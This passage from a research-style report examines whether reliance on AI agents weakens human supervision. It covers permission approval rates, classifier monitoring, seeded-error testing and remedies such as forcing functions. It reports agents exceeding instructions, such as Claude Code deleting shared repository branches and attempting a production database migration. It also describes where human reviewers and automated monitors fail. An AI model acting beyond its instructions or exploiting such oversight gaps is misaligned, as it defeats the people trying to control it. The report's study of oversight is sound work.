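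Suppose a system marks 90 of every 100 adenomas and the doctor finds 70% of the other ten, leaving three undetected. If her ability fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did in Poland, she would find about 55% of the ten, leaving four or five undetected. Missed adenomas would rise by about half, yet the hospital would still see a combined detection rate above 95%. These numbers are invented, because neither colonoscopy study recorded how often doctors found something that the AI had missed.

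For a developer, doing the work and checking it are more separate skills. A person can forget how to write a piece of code and still recognise that it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin therefore left code writing out of their quiz and focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they considered most important for overseeing AI-written code. They found the largest gap in debugging, and this result is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring supervision.

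Even so, a programmer who is asked about an error on a quiz knows there may be one to find. The developer at step 38 of the migration gets no such hint and has to decide whether to look at all. She might score well on the quiz and still approve the deletion without reading it, or score badly and refuse it because she never lets an agent delete anything.

*Looks Fine to Me* found that people who rated themselves as better programmers caught more of the silent defects in an agent's code. Together with Shen and Tamkin's result, this suggests that people who learn with AI end up less skilled and therefore miss more faults. But the two studies measured different skills in different people. Shen and Tamkin found that assistance reduced knowledge of a library that programmers had met half an hour earlier, while *Looks Fine to Me* found that general experience with Python helped people find faults.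 It also found that frequent delegation to agents made no clear difference to how well people found them.

To test whether relying on an AI system erodes people's skill and thereby makes them worse at supervising it, researchers would have to measure the same people's use of the system, their unaided skill and the faults they catch while supervising it. None of the withdrawal studies did this. Their results make it plausible that operators who leave the work to an agent become worse at supervising it, and give stronger reason to expect that they will have trouble when they have to take over the work themselves.

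## Records, interviews and surveys from deployed agents

The experiments with AI agents lasted minutes or hours, and the participants had none of their own data at risk. People who use agents at work have real stakes and months of exposure. But nobody plants known faults in ordinary work, so researchers usually can't count the faults that operators miss. They also rarely have a comparison group of similar people doing the same work without an agent. Evidence from deployed agents is therefore better at showing what operators do than why they do it.

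### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic argues that users approving 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code suggests that many click through by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of prompts deserved refusal. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

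Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they have not stopped exercising judgement. A plan arrives before the work starts, when changes are easy to make, and it describes the work in ordinary language. Users with limited attention might sensibly focus on plans for those reasons. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed file names. Anthropic does not report their reasons, so we can't tell how often users are catching a mistake, such as merging customers who share an email address. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do.

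The approval rate may be rising. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in an earlier article, so refusals appear to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users were also exempting many routine commands from approval, which should have lowered the approval rate by leaving a larger share of questionable commands among the prompts. The rise could therefore mean that people were paying less attention, but it could also mean that newer models proposed fewer bad commands or that Anthropic counted different users or prompts the second time.

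### Permissions given in advance

Many Claude Code users no longer review some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without an approval prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which will run whatever program it is given. A developer might allow Python so that the agent can run her tests, but the rule would also let the agent run a script that deletes the customer table from her database.

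Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, so nearly everyone who had written a rule had given up most of their control over shell commands. They may not have realised this. If so, they had misunderstood the rule, which a new user could do as easily as an experienced one.

The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. This is one of the few trends in the published data, but it is weak evidence that people grow careless. A rule stays in force until the user removes it, so the share would tend to rise as users had more time to write one, even if their attitudes never changed.

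A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. This can be reasonable if the agent works in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, though Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. The published figures don't show how many of these sessions ran in such an environment. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted the automatic classifier because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic published this account to promote the classifier and gave no measurements of fatigue.

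People also let agents work for longer. In a separate analysis, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before handing back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or given it larger tasks. The figure covers only the longest turns, so typical users may have changed much less.

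These records show that many operators choose to supervise less, but not whether those operators have become worse at supervising when they try. A developer who bypasses the checks for a throwaway project might still review a production migration as well as before.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and under the classifier. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

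Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of only the flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two arrangements were equally safe. Suppose each arrangement had 100,000 sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 63. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if automatic sessions ran longer and so had more chances to be flagged for something minor. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it examined or what share of each kind its systems flagged.

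Users also chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, because the classifier did not become the default until August. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as the classifier did.

The grading adds further uncertainty, because the model had to judge from the record whether the user had asked for an action, and Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions appeared in an approval prompt. An action allowed by a user's own rule would have run without anyone having the chance to refuse it.

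If the difference is real, it favours the classifier over manual approval as people currently use it. It wouldn't show that those people were once better at reviewing commands. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare new and long-standing users doing similar work, or follow the same users over time.

Outside researchers can't easily make that comparison. In a post about opening its usage data to three research institutions, Anthropic acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies reflect real usage but often focus on the company's own questions. Researchers can use public datasets instead, but these lean towards casual use.

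### Real overreach and late discovery

The earlier article on the classifier describes evidence better suited to studying supervision. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude Code tried to do something dangerous that went beyond an employee's instructions. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, Claude Code misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it tried to run a migration on a production database. In all 52 cases, either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

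Anthropic reports only the combined total of refused actions and actions flagged later. Separate counts would give a rough idea of how often employees stop real overreach, though they would still leave out actions that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions. People had caught all 52, at the time or later, so this figure may not apply to the kinds of overreach that people miss altogether. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

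Even a fully alert operator would discover some faults late, because they give no sign until their consequences appear. Late discovery therefore doesn't by itself show that supervision has weakened. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Discovering mistakes this late does make it harder for operators to learn what the agent's failures look like.

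### Agents limited to a few steps

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Many of these agents do far less on their own than a coding agent that works for 45 minutes. Of the 60 systems whose builders reported the number of steps, 68% ran for at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Most of the interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. They said they chose these limits to keep the agents reliable.

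An agent limited to ten steps would stop at least three times before the end of the forty-step migration. The first stop would come soon after the plan, while the original table was still intact. Short runs therefore give the operator more chances to intervene before a mistake spreads. They also give her more decisions to make, which could lead to approval fatigue. The survey did not measure how carefully anyone made those decisions.

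The earlier figure of 74% of systems relying on human evaluation is based on only 31 systems, so it represents about 23. "Human evaluation" includes both experts who test an agent during development and operators who approve its actions in use. In one interviewed team, an agent suggests how to fix a technical fault and an engineer decides whether to carry out the fix. This keeps a person in control only if the engineer can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

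Some teams have an AI model score each output. They send the doubtful outputs to experts and have people check a random sample of the confident ones, which could reveal faults that would otherwise be missed. Pan and colleagues do not report how many faults any of these checks found.

The survey ran from July to October 2025, so these limits may already be looser. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The respondents also built agents, so they know how often an agent is supposed to stop but may not know what the operator does when it stops.

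### Right answers by the wrong method

Unlike usage records, fieldwork can show how people find a fault. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society research institute, July 2026), Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The proper method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. Its answer fell within the accepted range only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

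Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher could check this quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. They alternate when a fly walks, so the lines should move in opposite directions, and if they didn't, something had gone wrong. But he also described an error that would leave the plot looking plausible. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame.

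Both cases fit Bainbridge's view that the person monitoring a system needs the knowledge of someone who does the work. The plot is useful only to someone who knows how flies walk, and even that person could not rely on it to find everything. Reading the full record instead is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking those messages would take about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

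The laboratory's scientists also disagreed about how much of the method to specify beforehand. An agent given only the goal and the data had to work out the method itself and could make bad assumptions. If the scientists also specified the steps, they did part of the intellectual work, and a success was weaker evidence of the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Operators who move their supervision to the start of a run face a similar choice. Writing detailed instructions might keep a scientist in practice, but it reduces the benefit of using an agent.

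Passi and Singh do not show that anyone's judgement deteriorated. The scientists were there to evaluate agents, had reference answers and examined the runs afterwards. They had more time and more reason for suspicion than someone using an agent to finish an analysis to a deadline. They still needed to inspect the method, which suggests that a user with a deadline could easily accept an answer like the one based on a single fly.

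### Confidence in checking

A drop in people's confidence might be a sign that they are losing the ability to check AI output. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The share who thought they could check solutions to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. The share who thought they could solve such problems alone fell from 90% to 73%.

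The groups were small and their membership changed. The final 68% was 15 of 22 people, compared with 18 of 21 in the first survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The proportion of students also rose from 43% to 61%. No comparison group used AI less, so any real change may have had nothing to do with AI.

Each survey also included the same four mathematics problems. Confidence moved in the opposite direction on the hardest one, which asked for the most profitable plan under several constraints.

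| Hardest problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| Thought the solution was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Thought they could prove it correct | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| Gave a correct answer | 50% | 47% | 48% |

People became surer of their answers without becoming more accurate. A supervisor who did the same would be less likely to recheck a faulty result. But the confidence questions were meant for people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, while the accuracy figures include everyone who answered, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may partly reflect who was counted in each measure. One table in the paper gives the last accuracy figure as 13%, but the paper's count of 11 correct answers out of 23 supports the 48% shown here.

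Hümmer and colleagues did not test whether participants could find a mistake in an AI system's solution, though they suggest this for future research. The participants used chat tools and did not supervise agents. The survey shows how unreliable confidence can be as a measure of the ability to check an AI system's solutions, but not whether that ability changed.

Engineers' own accounts of losing skill have a similar weakness. Users in the *Hedwig* survey, for example, reported concern about losing skill, not a measured loss. Self-reports can also miss a real decline. Some people in *Looks Fine to Me* noticed their lapses only after a failure, and an engineer who can no longer recognise a bad migration may likewise not find out until one goes wrong.

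### Conversations that could distort judgement

Records of conversations cover many more people, though few of them are supervising anything. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

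The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development.

The low rate for software is only slightly reassuring about agents, because the initial screening removed purely technical exchanges as irrelevant and the researchers were not looking for missed faults. If Claude wrongly told a developer that her migration was safe, the conversation might look ordinary.

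A model graded the conversations here too. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The test therefore leaves considerable doubt about the exact rates.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. This supports one premise of Mitchell and colleagues' feedback loop, but it doesn't show that training on those ratings made later models worse. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues are uncertain why, but mention that the kinds of users giving feedback or users' trust in AI may have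 changed.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation does not count as disempowered. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. A developer supervising a migration needs her skill to see what the agent is doing, so losing it could count. But they examined conversations one at a time, and a loss that develops over a year of work would rarely show in any one of them.

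## Trials of measures meant to keep supervision effective

Trials of remedies can help explain why supervision fails. If a measure aimed at one mechanism helps supervisors catch errors again, that mechanism probably contributed to the failure. For example, if a developer catches more bad commands after a break, she was probably tired before it. The inference is weaker when a measure would help anybody. For example, most people check better with more time, whether or not an agent has made them careless.

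Mitchell and colleagues list possible measures in six categories. They take most of them from earlier research and report no trials of their own. The table marks a measure as untested if neither they nor the agent experiments described earlier report a trial of it with people supervising agents.

| Category | Main measures | Tested on people supervising agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Judging before seeing the system's answer; choosing when to see it; answering questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?"; approving risky actions | Only ordinary approval prompts |
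| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviews in batches; automatic checks; better displays | All except batches |
| Behavioural monitoring | Seeded errors; tracking review times and refusals; later audits | Seeded errors as a measurement, not as a remedy; the rest untested |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without assistance; practice in judging outputs and noticing one's own lapses | Untested |
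| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Untested |
| Role design | Expert reviewers who don't benefit from approval; rewards for careful review | Untested |

### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions make people stop and think when they decide, as checklists do in medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system recommended a replacement and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

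In the first forcing design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation. In the third, they saw it only if they pressed a button.

| | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
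| Chose the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. They didn't improve overall accuracy, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% accuracy, compared with 72%, by a rough calculation). Some of the improvement therefore came from people trusting the AI less in general, although they also became somewhat better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

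The three designs did not differ significantly, and the table combines them, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of answering first. People who never pressed the button worked without AI, which would have raised their accuracy on these meals. The result is better evidence that people accept recommendations without much thought than that seeing an answer first distorts their judgement. Answering first may not prevent slower changes, since it did not stop the drift in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

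People tended to do better against wrong recommendations when they liked and trusted the system less. But on average, participants liked the forcing designs only slightly less than immediate recommendations, rating them 3.62 and 3.78 out of 5, and the difference was not statistically significant. They rated working without AI 3.13, significantly lower than the forcing designs. They also found the forcing designs more complex than immediate recommendations. An employer could probably introduce such a design without much resistance, but a company competing for users has less reason to.

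The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% on the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance.

Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing to an AI system's plans for writing tasks, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm performance.

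A 30-second wait before each of the developer's 24 requests would add 12 minutes to a half-hour run. Asking for her judgement once, before she reads the plan, would take less time. If she had to write down what should happen to customers who share an email address, she might think of married couples.

### Explanations that people can check

Designers add explanations so that people can see where a system's reasoning goes wrong. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In signal detection terms, people needed more evidence before objecting but did not get better at finding errors.

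Buçinca and colleagues can't settle whether their explanations did harm, because everyone who saw a recommendation could also see an explanation of it.

Explanations seem to help when they make answers easy to check. In a study of language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Lumbroso, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people distinguished the two better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

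This supports the rational neglect account, in which people skip checks that take more effort than they save. If people notice errors again when checking is easier, they had not lost the ability to judge. In the migration, an explanation that "duplicates share an email address" gives the developer a reason to approve. A list of ten merged pairs, with names and postal addresses taken directly from the database, would let her see within seconds that some pairs are different people. However, somebody has to know which evidence to display.

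### Seeded errors at airports

Airport security has used seeded errors for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US checkpoints would soon use software that adds images of guns and other threats to the X-rays of real bags. Officials hoped this would make screeners more diligent.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how the method works. The software typically adds an image of a threat to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of these threats must have extra training.

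The method is meant to counter people's known tendency to miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss more targets when only about 2% of images contain one than when half do. They also raise fewer false alarms, which means they are less inclined to report a target, and they look at fewer objects in each image. Seeded errors make targets more common and remind operators that failures happen, much as variable reliability did in the 1993 flight experiment.

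Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million seeded threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these threats predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure something useful, but it doesn't show that they improve detection, because the study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without them.

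The closest evidence of improved supervision of agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants caught more defects after seeing which of their earlier solutions were wrong.

Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many seeded errors. About 100 seeded threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues say decisions about individuals need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 390 threats per screener. If 2.9% of a developer's requests were seeded with errors, the same rate as at this airport, she would need to review about 3,450 requests to see 100 seeded errors, or 144 runs like the migration. An employer could detect a decline much sooner by combining the results of a whole team.

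Operators may also learn to spot the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the surrounding items were easier to find, but removing that clue would have raised the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so poor fakes were a minor problem there. A fake command might be easier to recognise if, for example, it was unrelated to the agent's task.

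At many checkpoints, a screener's score is only the share of seeded threats caught, so a screener could raise it by reporting more bags. Some airports reward or penalise staff on this score, which gives screeners a reason to over-report. An employer that monitors developers this way would therefore also need to count the sound commands they refuse. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the records to judge performance.

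### Practice without assistance

Having operators regularly do the underlying task without the system is meant to limit skill decay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but they cite no trial showing that it preserves operators' ability to supervise an agent.

Airports are again the closest working example. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports several studies in which screeners needed recurrent computer-based training to keep detecting threats at a high rate, and international rules require such training. But these screeners practise finding threats, which is their job. The equivalent for a developer would be practice in finding faults in migrations, whereas under Mitchell and colleagues' proposal she would write some migrations herself.

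Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, those unaided examinations were not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on what they had missed might have worked better. Working unaided also means giving up some of the benefit of automation, about a tenth for a developer who works without the agent one day in ten.

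### Breaks, rotation and larger reviews

Breaks and rotation are meant to reduce fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer seeded threats after ten minutes, and their detection rate then fell faster as the shift continued. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes.

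*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that radiologists reading screening mammograms mostly improved with time on the task. The paper suggests this is partly because the image stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, whereas a radar signal disappears. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, finds that evidence on how long people should work without a break often appears contradictory, possibly because jobs differ.

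A permission prompt also stays open until the developer answers it, so approving commands may be more like a radiologist's work than a radar operator's. If so, short breaks would help developers less than they help people watching a live system. Refusals fell after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that breaks might still help developers, but nobody tested whether a break would have reversed the fall.

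Another drawback of rotation is that a colleague who takes over at step 30, though fresh, doesn't know what happened at step 21 and, like Bainbridge's manual operators, would need time to catch up.

Batch review is meant to reduce approval fatigue by requiring fewer decisions. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. The developer's 24 requests might become three reviews, covering the plan, the converted table and the final deletion. In the second review, she could compare the number of records before and after conversion. Reviewers can also notice patterns across a batch that they would miss when approving changes one at a time.

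The only related evidence from agents is Ting Yan's short permission study, in which people did no better when they had fewer harmless requests to judge. Batching also delays the first chance to intervene, so it suits only work that the operator can undo.

### Supporting the operator

People disagree about what to do when operators miss too many faults. Mitchell and colleagues argue that operators need much more support and that no single measure is enough. They say developers should build friction and better displays into agents, and employers should provide breaks, training and rewards for careful review. They think better explanations alone would fail because they rely on the same abilities that using agents weakens. They add that breaks, rotation and deliberately planted errors still help when an operator's judgement is already poor, because they don't depend on her noticing that she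 needs them.

The trials give this position moderate support. The forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy in a simple task, and similar designs failed in a harder one. A combination might do better, but no one has tested it. Nearly all the measures also take up the operator's time, which she usually has an agent to save.

### Machines for routine checks, people for plans

Another answer is to let machines check routine actions and keep people for plans and high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's move to automatic classifiers follows this approach. Ghanem argues that people must keep only three functions: deciding what the system ought to do, answering for the outcome, and stopping the system as a last resort. How much else to automate depends on an action's consequences and urgency, whether people can reverse and verify it, and whether an attacker might interfere. In support,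 Ghanem notes that AI systems in a 2025 US government competition found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities without human help.

Some kinds of machine check catch far more faults than others. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared three ways of testing research claims against recorded evidence containing 553 seeded faults. A fixed-rule program found all of them, while two versions of a language-model judge found 61.8% and 57.7%. But fixed rules catch only faults that somebody has thought to specify, as with the limit on record counts in the migration.

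Under this arrangement, a person supervises the checker as well as the agent. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look at patterns across many cases and redesign the system instead of correcting single outputs. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who did part of this job by deliberately recreating known failures to confirm that the automated tests would catch them. The operator still had to know which failures were worth recreating. The project's checks covered 69 of 84 security concerns that people outside the project had identified independently.

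Supervision could weaken in the same way at this level, even as the whole arrangement becomes safer. Suppose that ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous and that a classifier blocks about nine of them, close to the 89% it blocked in Anthropic's experiment. A developer who audits the commands it allowed is looking for one in almost 10,000, and people tend to miss rare targets. She also gets less practice judging single commands, and she may see only a summary of them. But even if she catches nothing, only one dangerous command gets through, compared with eight or nine if she had reviewed all 10,000 herself and performed like Anthropic's testers.

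That advantage shrinks if the remaining failures are the severe ones, or if the agent and its checker share blind spots. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues in which language models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Lumbroso argues, without measuring it, that when agents supervise agents, each may learn what the level above will approve, and errors could then accumulate unnoticed.

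AI companies already supervise many of their own agents this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the material. They estimate that people see at most one record in a million. At 50 a week, reviewers would need about two years to clear an incident that produced 5,000 flags, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

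Fast detection does not guarantee a fast response. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

Apollo Research has tested automatic monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI by planting faults in agent records. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published test of this kind for the people who review what the monitors flag. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say whether those reviewers are effective or whether they are getting worse.

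### Limiting autonomy to what people can supervise

Others would restrict the system instead. Baum and colleagues would postpone high-risk deployments that can't meet their conditions for anticipatory oversight, and Gaube and colleagues accept that supervision may sometimes be humanly impossible. Pistillo and colleagues ask AI companies to list the decisions they will reserve for people, such as approving large training runs or the internal deployment of a model. They also ask companies to report how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals, because a person can have the final say and still approve whatever an agent suggests.

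If a developer can properly review only 20 commands an hour, the agent must not exceed that rate. This limit doesn't depend on an untested remedy, and it can also protect against unforeseen failures, provided it covers irreversible actions such as deletion.

But keeping a person involved can slow the work considerably. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that waiting were the only constraint, removing the person would make the work up to five times faster. They expect competition to push companies towards removing people for this reason, so a voluntary limit may not last.

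A limit also needs regular adjustment. Twenty commands an hour may suit a developer who wrote migrations by hand last year, but she can lose that skill while supervising even a slow agent. Her employer would have to keep measuring what she catches, and either lower the limit as she catches fewer errors or give her enough practice to recover the skill.

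## Tests that could confirm or refute the claim

When a developer catches fewer of an agent's errors each month, her employer can't tell from the decline alone whether she is tired, is out of practice, or has learned, correctly, that dangerous commands are rare. The claim that using a system weakens supervision combines five narrower claims, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
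|---|---|---|
| Detection falls with exposure | Operators catch fewer faults after many requests than after few | They catch as many or more |
| Operators lose sensitivity and don't just become less suspicious | They get worse at telling faulty requests from sound ones | They refuse fewer requests of both kinds but tell them apart as well as before |
| The agent influences operators before their first chance to intervene | What they read beforehand changes their first decision, even with the decisive evidence in front of them | They decide the same way whatever they read |
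| Lost skill is what impairs supervision | Operators who lose skill miss more faults, and practice restores both | Skill falls but detection does not, or practice restores only skill |
| The joint result of person and machine gets worse | More harm gets past the two together as use continues | Total harm falls, even if the operator catches a smaller share of failures |

The joint result could improve even if the other four claims were true, because a better system leaves the operator fewer errors to miss.

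### Seeded errors at random points

Records of real work come close to testing whether detection falls. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has to approve) from AI agents over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

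Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because they would expect reviewers with a well-founded trust in agents to keep inspecting the code as closely. But better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so approvals could rise and comments fall even if everyone still read every line. The companies behind the agents updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether operators disagree with an agent less over time, but a decline could also mean that the agent had improved.

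Seeded errors remove the ambiguity because the researchers know which requests are faulty. Each developer would answer about 150 requests from an agent, and software would replace one harmless request with a dangerous one at a random point. Random placement would prevent systematic differences between developers who see the dangerous request early and those who see it late. Such differences may have existed in Anthropic's experiment. Researchers would have to set the position of the dangerous request for each developer in advance and keep track of anyone who left before reaching it.

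Researchers could vary the number of approval requests and the length of the session separately. If developers who answered 20 requests in two hours did as badly as those who answered 150 in the same time, the cause would be time at work rather than the number of approvals.

The seeded errors themselves need checking. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five conditions for using planted faults to test automatic auditors of agents:

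- The fault matches a documented kind of failure.
- No trivial rule can find it from traces of how the researchers planted it.
- Faulty and clean runs otherwise look alike.
- The label does not depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the fault is real.

Their own planted faults did not meet this standard. One set contained a marker that a simple rule found every time. In another part of their data, the permission a task needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on order found all 510 unneeded permissions. Developers in a long experiment could likewise learn to recognise the fakes, which would raise their catch rate without helping them catch real faults at work.

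### Less able or less suspicious

If detection does fall, researchers need to know whether operators have become less able to recognise faults or just less inclined to object. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 for 50% and about −1 for 16%. The underlying model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, assumes that commands give an operator varying impressions of danger. The impressions average higher for dangerous commands than for safe ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. When d′ is zero, she can't tell the two kinds apart.

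A common measure of the criterion is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is higher when people need more evidence before they object. The next table applies both measures to the fall in refusals from about 17% to about 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic did not report false-alarm rates, so those are assumed.

| | Hits | False alarms (assumed) | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
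| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if false alarms also fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

If false alarms stay at 3%, the testers have lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. (The criterion c also rises in this case, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which shifts as they move closer together.) If false alarms fall to 0.5%, the testers are as sensitive as before and have only become less suspicious. The results for dangerous commands are the same in both cases, so the test must also count false alarms on safe commands.

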